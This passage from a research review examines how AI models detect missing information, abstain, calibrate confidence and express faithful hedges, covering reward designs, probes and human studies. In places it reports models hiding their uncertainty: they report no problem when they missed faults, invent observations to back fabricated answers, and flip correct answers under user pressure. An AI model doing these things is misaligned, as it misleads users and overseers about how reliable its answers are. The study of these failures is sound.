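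Like Zhou and colleagues' unhelpful passages, an incomplete document can make a model fail at something it could do without the document. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) had models look for 24 faults that they could detect by comparing two texts. Some runs added an official-looking record that lacked the relevant entries. With the record, the number of faults found fell from 23 to 1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 23 to 9 for GPT-5.5, and from 17 to 9 for Claude Opus 4.5. When models missed a fault, they nearly always reported no problem at all.

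The closest visual case is Luo and colleagues' set of edited photos, such as a bicycle with its handlebar removed. No visual token represents the missing handlebar, and models that got 94% to 100% of the original photos right often reported that the removed part was visible. The comparison with a deleted line of text is only partial, because a model can still inspect the image patches where the handlebar should be, while the deleted line leaves no such place to inspect.

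### Answering, stopping or searching again

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that reasoning models often recognize that a question lacks necessary information but answer anyway, much as models did with videos that hid the outcome. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised one Qwen3 model's abstention rate from 21.1% to 63.6%, but the model still abstained less often than it detected missing information.

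Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, designed rewards for this decision. The model sees a question with five retrieved passages and either answers or says "I don't know". An answer earns

reward = 2c − 1 − 0.5 × (q − c)²

where c is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is now the average probability of the tokens in the reply. A wrong answer with a q of 95% therefore scores −1.45, and one with a q of 20% scores −1.02. Abstaining earns

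reward = 0.5 × (2u − 1)

where u is the estimated probability that the model would get this question right less than half the time when it answers. The estimate comes from the model's other replies to the same question. If three of those are wrong and none are right, u is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, and abstaining earns 0.44. If three are right and none are wrong, u is 6% and abstaining costs 0.44. Abstaining always earns more than a wrong answer and never more than a right one.

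After this training, 68.7% of Llama-3-8B's answers were right, averaged over three sets of questions, compared with 64.6% after TruthRL, an earlier method that always gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. Some of this gain comes from answering fewer questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the published scores imply that the model answered about 39% of questions after CalibraRL and 53% after TruthRL. Right answers exceeded wrong ones by 14.4 per 100 questions with CalibraRL and 14.3 with TruthRL, so CalibraRL is better there only if an error does more harm than a right answer does good. With Qwen2.5-7B, the same difference averaged 20.9 with CalibraRL and 15.4 with TruthRL over the three sets, which is a real improvement.

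CalibraRL also lowered the ECE of the models' token probabilities by an average of 30.8% compared with the untrained models. This comparison doesn't show how much the confidence term contributed. Removing that term lowered the accuracy of the answers the models gave by only about one point.

CalibraRL works with a fixed set of passages and can't request more. Deciding whether to search again is harder, because low confidence can have two causes. A model might be 50% sure because the search missed a page that a second search would find, in which case it should search again, or because the collection doesn't contain the answer, in which case it should stop. *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (2026) asks a model for an answer and its confidence after each search, using the same fixed sequence of passages for every decision rule. The main lesson, according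 to Ravuri (2026) in *RCL*, is that calibration changes which questions a system commits to answering, but confidence doesn't fully capture the value of another search.

Ravuri's own method, for writing code in a company's private codebase, doesn't ask the model how confident it is in its answer. It uses a map of which functions call which to list what the new code will probably need, and then computes

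confidence = coverage × (1 − novelty)

Coverage is the share of the needed functions that the search found. Novelty is an estimate of how unfamiliar the missing ones are to the model. If the search found three of five functions, coverage is 0.6. Confidence is then 0.54 if the missing functions are common ones with a novelty of 0.1, and 0.12 if their novelty is 0.8. The model writes the code if confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise, the system searches for the missing functions by name, and it marks the code for human review if confidence is still low after a set number of rounds.

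Like the list of facts in Fox and colleagues' study, the map lets a program check whether something is missing. Most of the warning therefore comes from outside the model, which only helps estimate how familiar the missing functions look. Ravuri cautions against trusting that estimate alone.

The evidence that the method works is very limited so far. In a pilot with nine requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6, it triggered a second search for three. On those three, calls to functions that don't exist fell from seven to three. On the other six, the model got identical input with and without the method, and the totals for such calls were four and three, so the count varies somewhat by chance.

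## Whether this self-knowledge can support honest hedging

When a system can't search again or take another photo, it has to give the user the answer it has. It can still hedge with wording that tells the user how much, and ideally why, to doubt the answer. For the hedging to be honest, a signal inside the model has to affect what the model writes, and people have to understand the result.

### Accurate, faithful and useful hedges

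A hedge is **accurate** if it matches the error rate, as calibrated confidence does. It is **faithful** if it reflects the model's own state when it answered. It is **useful** if it helps the listener decide what to do. A model could give any of these replies about the receipt with the smeared digit:

- "The total is $47.60. AI can make mistakes, so please check important information."
- "The total is $47.60. I'm 55% sure."
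- "The total is $41.60 or $47.60. The second digit is smudged and could be a 1 or a 7."

The stock disclaimer is true, but the model would add it to a sharp receipt too, so it carries no information about this one. The percentage can be accurate and faithful, but it doesn't show the user what to check. With the reply about the smudge, the user can look at one digit on the paper receipt or compare both amounts with a bank statement. The user can also check the hedge, because a smudge is visible in the photo. But the reply gives no odds, so the user may think the two amounts are equally likely when the model strongly favours one.

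A model's hedging can be faithful to its internal state without being accurate. If a model misreads a sharp receipt and all its internal evidence indicates a 7, then "The total is $47.60" is faithful but wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) calls such errors "honest mistakes" and argues that only better knowledge can remove them. A hedge can also be accurate and useful without reflecting the answering model's state, for example if a program added "this total may be wrong" whenever a separate selector such as SIEVES gave a low score.

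### Four premises

The case for relying on a model's own hedges has four premises:

1. **The model has a signal that its answer is unreliable.** This is often true when an image is damaged but some evidence remains, as in moderate fog, but a probe for true size found almost nothing when apparent sizes were misleading.
2. **The signal can affect the words.** Training lowered a model's stated confidence sharply when the image was missing, but without such training, models often answered questions about cut-off videos that their activations distinguished from complete ones.
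3. **The signal still works for new kinds of failure.** Yao and colleagues' probes for misread text did worse on datasets they weren't trained on.
4. **Listeners understand the words as intended.** The experiments on fog, video and retrieval measured only the models, so the evidence has to come from studies of readers.

The third premise looks weakest because most successful methods were tested on the same kind of failure they were tuned on. The second depends a good deal on how the question is asked. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) added an "unknown" option to yes/no questions about degraded images, but most models still rarely chose it, much as the small models kept answering "No" when shown images with thick fog.

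### Matching words to internal uncertainty

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a way to measure faithfulness in text models. For a reply that makes one claim, the formula is

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

Decisiveness is the probability a reader would assign to the claim from its wording alone. Confidence is the share of 20 newly sampled answers that don't contradict the claim. Faithfulness is one minus the gap between the two. Suppose a model writes "$47.60" and nine of the 20 samples give another amount. Confidence is 11/20 = 0.55 and the unhedged reply has a decisiveness of 1, so faithfulness is 0.55. If the model had written "probably $47.60", and readers took "probably" to mean 70%, faithfulness would be 0.85.

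The overall score gives equal weight to ten levels of confidence, so a model can't do well just by being sure most of the time. A model that never hedges gets 0.5. On two sets of factual questions, five GPT and Gemini models scored between 0.52 and 0.57, and none hedged unless asked to. Telling the models to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, but they often hedged when confident and sounded sure when they weren't.

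Even 0.70 is less impressive than it looks, because a model that always sounded exactly 50% sure would be off by 0.25 on average and score 0.75. The correlation between decisiveness and confidence was weak, and it is more informative than the score because it measures whether the model's hedging varies with its confidence.

Later work has improved on this, still with text models. *MetaFaith* (2025) tried prompts that encourage a model to reflect on its uncertainty. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, used training instead. Their models attach a confidence score to each sentence, and the reward is higher when the score matches how consistently the model gives that answer. The model also predicts how faithful its own scores are, and a reply with above-average faithfulness counts for more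 if this prediction is right. Finally, a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rewrites the reply with hedges that fit the scores. These are the average faithfulness scores over ten datasets:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Reinforcement learning without the self-prediction | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Full training, confidence as numbers | 0.84 | 0.83 |
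| Full training, rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

With a MetaFaith prompt, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70. The study uses a revised metric, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2024. The gains probably don't come from adding the same hedge to every answer, because the training worked about equally well at all levels of confidence.

Faithfulness can also improve while the accuracy of the model's confidence gets worse. In Llama, adding the self-prediction raised faithfulness from 0.77 to 0.84 but worsened the Brier score from 0.20 to 0.26. The Brier score here compares the model's internal confidence with its accuracy. In Qwen, both measures improved. Another model writes the hedges, so the trained model has learned only to give faithful numbers, which is enough for a product that can run both models.

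This method treats consistency as the model's true confidence, which can be misleading for images. Each new sample generates an answer from the same visual tokens, so if those tokens already represent the smear as a clear 7, all 20 answers may be 7. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that overconfident image representations in vision-language models made the sampled answers too uniform to reflect how ambiguous the image was. A model trained to match its own consistency would then learn to sound certain about some smeared digits. Answer probability or a probe might be a better training target.

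### A measurement or a witness's report

Researchers also disagree about what a stated confidence is. On the calibration view, it is a measurement, to be judged by how closely it matches how often the model is right. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) takes this view further than most. It treats false answers, stereotyped characters in stories and thousand-token reasoning about 2 + 3 as forms of miscalibration, and argues that calibration should become a primary target of evaluation and training. It also acknowledges that expected calibration error (ECE), which comes from work on classifiers, misses many of these failures.

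*Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, calls this a category error. When a model writes "I'm 95% sure", it is testifying, like a witness reporting what they saw. A witness has to give reasons, and their confidence has to fit those reasons. Their confidence also has to fall when they learn something that undermines the report, which philosophers call a defeater. If a witness admits that it was dark and they had lost their glasses, but is still 95% sure whose face they saw, the listener has reason to distrust them even without knowing how often they have been right before.

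The paper illustrates the idea with a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 30 images. The test added noise, hid part of the image, disputed the answer in text or pressured the model. Claude gave specific visual reasons, but when the image was mildly damaged, its stated confidence stayed close to the maximum even though the evidence it cited had weakened.

This small test covered only one model, which now has a successor. Results for mild damage are also hard to interpret, because a model that can still recognize nearly every object should remain nearly certain. Showing that confidence was too high on particular images would require testing many images at each level of damage and measuring the model's accuracy at each level. The paper presents the test only as an illustration.

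The claim of a category error seems too strong. The Brier score grades weather forecasts, which are also statements that people make to others and can be asked to justify. A statement can be both testimony and a fair object of measurement. Part of what the testimony view demands is already known as discrimination.

The view does add something about a model's reasons for its confidence. Suppose two models give identical answers with identical confidence, but one says it lowered its confidence because the second digit is smudged, and the other because the paper is yellow. They would get the same calibration and AUROC scores. A user told about the smudge will look at the digit, but one told about the paper learns nothing helpful. Researchers can test each reason by repairing the smudge or changing the paper's colour and checking whether confidence rises.

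### Naming the cause of the doubt

A model can correctly say why it might be wrong only if it can tell a failure to recognize something from a lack of knowledge about it. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, tested this with questions that require both recognizing something in a photo and knowing a fact about it. In one example, a model mistakes Mukden Palace for the Forbidden City and so places it in Beijing. In another, a model recognizes a moth's species but gets its native region wrong.

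They sorted the errors of four open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, as follows:

1. They asked whether the photo showed the correct thing, and asked again with three wrong names. A model recognized it only if it said yes once and no three times.
2. They took photos that the model did recognize and made them gradually worse, with blur, noise, compression and lower resolution, until recognition failed. These cases count as failures of visual evidence.
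3. If the model recognized the thing but answered wrongly, they repeated the question with its name included. A right answer now means that the model has the fact but couldn't retrieve it from the picture. Another wrong answer counts as an unknown fact.

They then trained probes on the activations from before the model began to answer. The scores below are areas under the precision–recall curve, a measure of how well a probe picks out one class, multiplied by 100:

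| Distinction | Best probe | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded photo or unfamiliar thing | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Right or wrong answer, once recognized | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Unknown fact or fact not retrieved | 53.5 | 49.8 |

Standard measures of answer uncertainty scored at most 34.0 on the first distinction, hardly better than random. This supports the point in Yona and colleagues' 2026 paper that a single confidence value can't show why a model is unsure.

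The probe may have scored 97.0 by detecting damage, without learning anything about recognition, because only the photos in one of the two classes had artificial damage. Vo and colleagues warn against applying the result to natural failures such as cropping or unusual angles. A damage detector may still be enough for a hedge, since "the photo is too blurred" is a judgment about the photo and gives the user a reason to take another one. The failure on facts also matters less than it seems, because the user should look up where a moth lives whether the model never learned it or can't retrieve it.

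They also used the probes to choose a remedy for each question, such as repairing the image or supplying a fact, and accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. But GPT-5 carried out the remedies, and in most cases the facts it supplied accounted for the largest share of the gain, so the increase is weak evidence that the probes found the right cause.

Less obvious cues can also reveal the source of uncertainty. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) separates uncertainty caused by the image, the text and a mismatch between them. On degraded images, uncertainty scores for Gemma 4 12B and Gemini 3.1 Pro provided no demonstrable information beyond what answer length already provided.

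A model can give a specific reason without having found the real cause. Models that made up the outcome of a hidden event usually supported it with invented observations, and a model could invent a smudge just as easily. A fair test would include sharp receipts that the model misreads, and count how often it blames damage that isn't there.

### Hedging and giving way

A model that retreats when a user disagrees can look modest. *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* (Pi, Miao and colleagues, 2025) studied this tendency, called sycophancy, by adding a user's opinion to yes/no questions about images and measuring the flip rate, the share of answers that changed. Reducing the images to a sixteenth of their resolution raised InternVL2-8B's flip rate from 19.5% to 22.2%. Qwen2-VL-72B's flip rate barely changed at a quarter of the resolution, from 10.8% to 10.9%.

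Pi and colleagues attribute the increase in flips to lower confidence in the image, but they inferred this from the resolution and didn't measure confidence. The flip rate also counts changes from wrong answers to right ones. If a model can hardly read a receipt and the user is holding the original, it makes sense for the model to give the user's opinion more weight. So a small increase in flips is not clearly a fault.

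A model should hedge because the evidence is unclear, not because a user objects. If a digit in a photo is smudged, the model should say so before anyone objects, and its description of the smudge shouldn't change when the user says "I don't think that's right." A model that first writes "$47.60" with no hedge and then writes "You're right, it's $41.60" has never told the user that the digit is hard to read. In the study's harshest case, the user responded to a correct answer only by saying that it seemed wrong and asking for another. InternVL2-8B's score then fell from 1,664 to 703, although asking for another answer to a yes/no question is close to telling the model to switch.

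Training a model to resist pressure from users can make it ignore corrections. Before training, Qwen2-VL-7B abandoned 13.0% of its right answers when the user suggested a wrong one, and corrected 34.4% of its wrong answers when the user suggested the right one. After ordinary fine-tuning, it abandoned only 0.6% of its right answers but corrected only 6.2% of its wrong ones. A version trained to describe the image and then judge the user's remark did better overall, abandoning 3.5% and correcting 28.9%. The model was never prompted to hedge in this study, so the results don't show whether admitting doubt at the start would make a model change its answers less often.

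### How people read hedges

The evidence that hedges help people comes mainly from text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people read three models' answers with explanations that sounded more or less certain, and judged how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers selected the explanations whose wording fit the model's internal confidence. With these, people's trust came closer to the model's accuracy for all three models, and people were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Their confidence was still generally less well calibrated than the model's own. The selection came after people had given their ratings, so the result shows what matching could achieve, but not how well a model would match its own wording to its confidence.

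Hedges are also imprecise. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) had people in seven languages read 560 answers with different hedges. For each answer, readers gave the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to assign to being right. The average range was 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language. Verbal hedges can therefore separate a few broad levels of confidence, but hedges meant to convey 60% and 70% will sound much the same.

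Readers of Italian and Hindi gave higher values than others to the least certain phrases, and readers of Japanese gave lower values to the most certain ones. Some of these differences may come from the phrases, because GPT-5 mini wrote different ones for each language. With seven to ten readers per language, differences between individuals also matter. The researchers excluded people whose ratings of very certain or very uncertain phrases seemed careless, so the real disagreement is probably somewhat larger.

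Terranova and colleagues also compared ways of measuring the confidence of 23 open text models. On multiple-choice questions, answer probabilities were best calibrated, followed by hedges and then stated percentages. Asking for a hedge made the probabilities less well calibrated, raising their expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.11 to 0.28. When the models wrote free answers, hedges did slightly better than token probabilities (0.49 against 0.54), but both were very poorly calibrated.

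A hedge such as "it could be a 1 or a 7" avoids part of this problem because the listener doesn't have to turn a vague word into a probability. Both studies used factual questions without images, so they don't show whether people act more sensibly on such a hedge than on "probably".

### Why training may reward guessing

Adam Kalai and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), attribute much of the problem to grading. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so training and selection for high scores favour guessing. They propose stating a confidence threshold in each question and deducting enough points for errors that answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above the threshold. For a threshold of 75%, the deduction is 3 points. The calculation is the same as for selective prediction,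 but here the model is given the penalty before it answers.

Another problem is that graders often can't reward hedges. A program that extracts "$47.60" from a reply gives the same mark whether or not the reply includes "probably". The judges in the experiments on hidden outcomes counted a hedged guess as a failure. A reward that takes stated confidence into account, such as the one Damani and colleagues used, gives the model a reason to report its doubts.

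Rewarding every hedge would be no better. Yona and colleagues point out that if a model hedges uniformly, its hedges don't show which answers are more likely to be wrong, even if the doubt they express matches its error rate. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 totals right and hedges on six of its ten errors and 18 of its right answers. Three-quarters of its 24 hedges would be false alarms. Hedging would still be informative, because 25% of the hedged totals would be wrong, compared with about 5% of the others. But a clerk who keeps finding that the hedged totals are correct may stop checking them.

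The same paper argues that hedging is nevertheless better than refusing to answer. In a simulation with an error rate of 25% and confidence with an AUROC of 0.71, a system that abstained enough to cut its error rate to 5% would lose 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still lose about 28%. Hedging keeps those answers available, but this advantage depends on someone reading the hedge. If accounting software stores only the amount, "probably $47.60" becomes $47.60, and abstaining would be safer.

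### What developers ask of their models

The main developers ask for roughly the kind of hedging these studies try to measure. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, listed expressing uncertainty as one way to limit harm from errors (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 29, 2026, announced a version organized around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), that value includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about.

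The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution says Claude should have calibrated uncertainty, acknowledge when it doesn't know something, and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. Claude's stated confidence should therefore be both accurate and faithful to its internal confidence, which is possible only if that internal confidence is well calibrated.

These documents describe goals, and OpenAI says that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), considers the new version similar in substance to the old one and criticizes it for including many new examples whose answers are obvious and so teach a model little about difficult cases. A partly legible digit is one such case, since both a confident total and a refusal would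 be wrong.

Kelly and colleagues measured how often models hedge when answering visual questions, which provides a rough check on these goals. Most of the wrong answers from both companies' models contained no hedge to warn the user.
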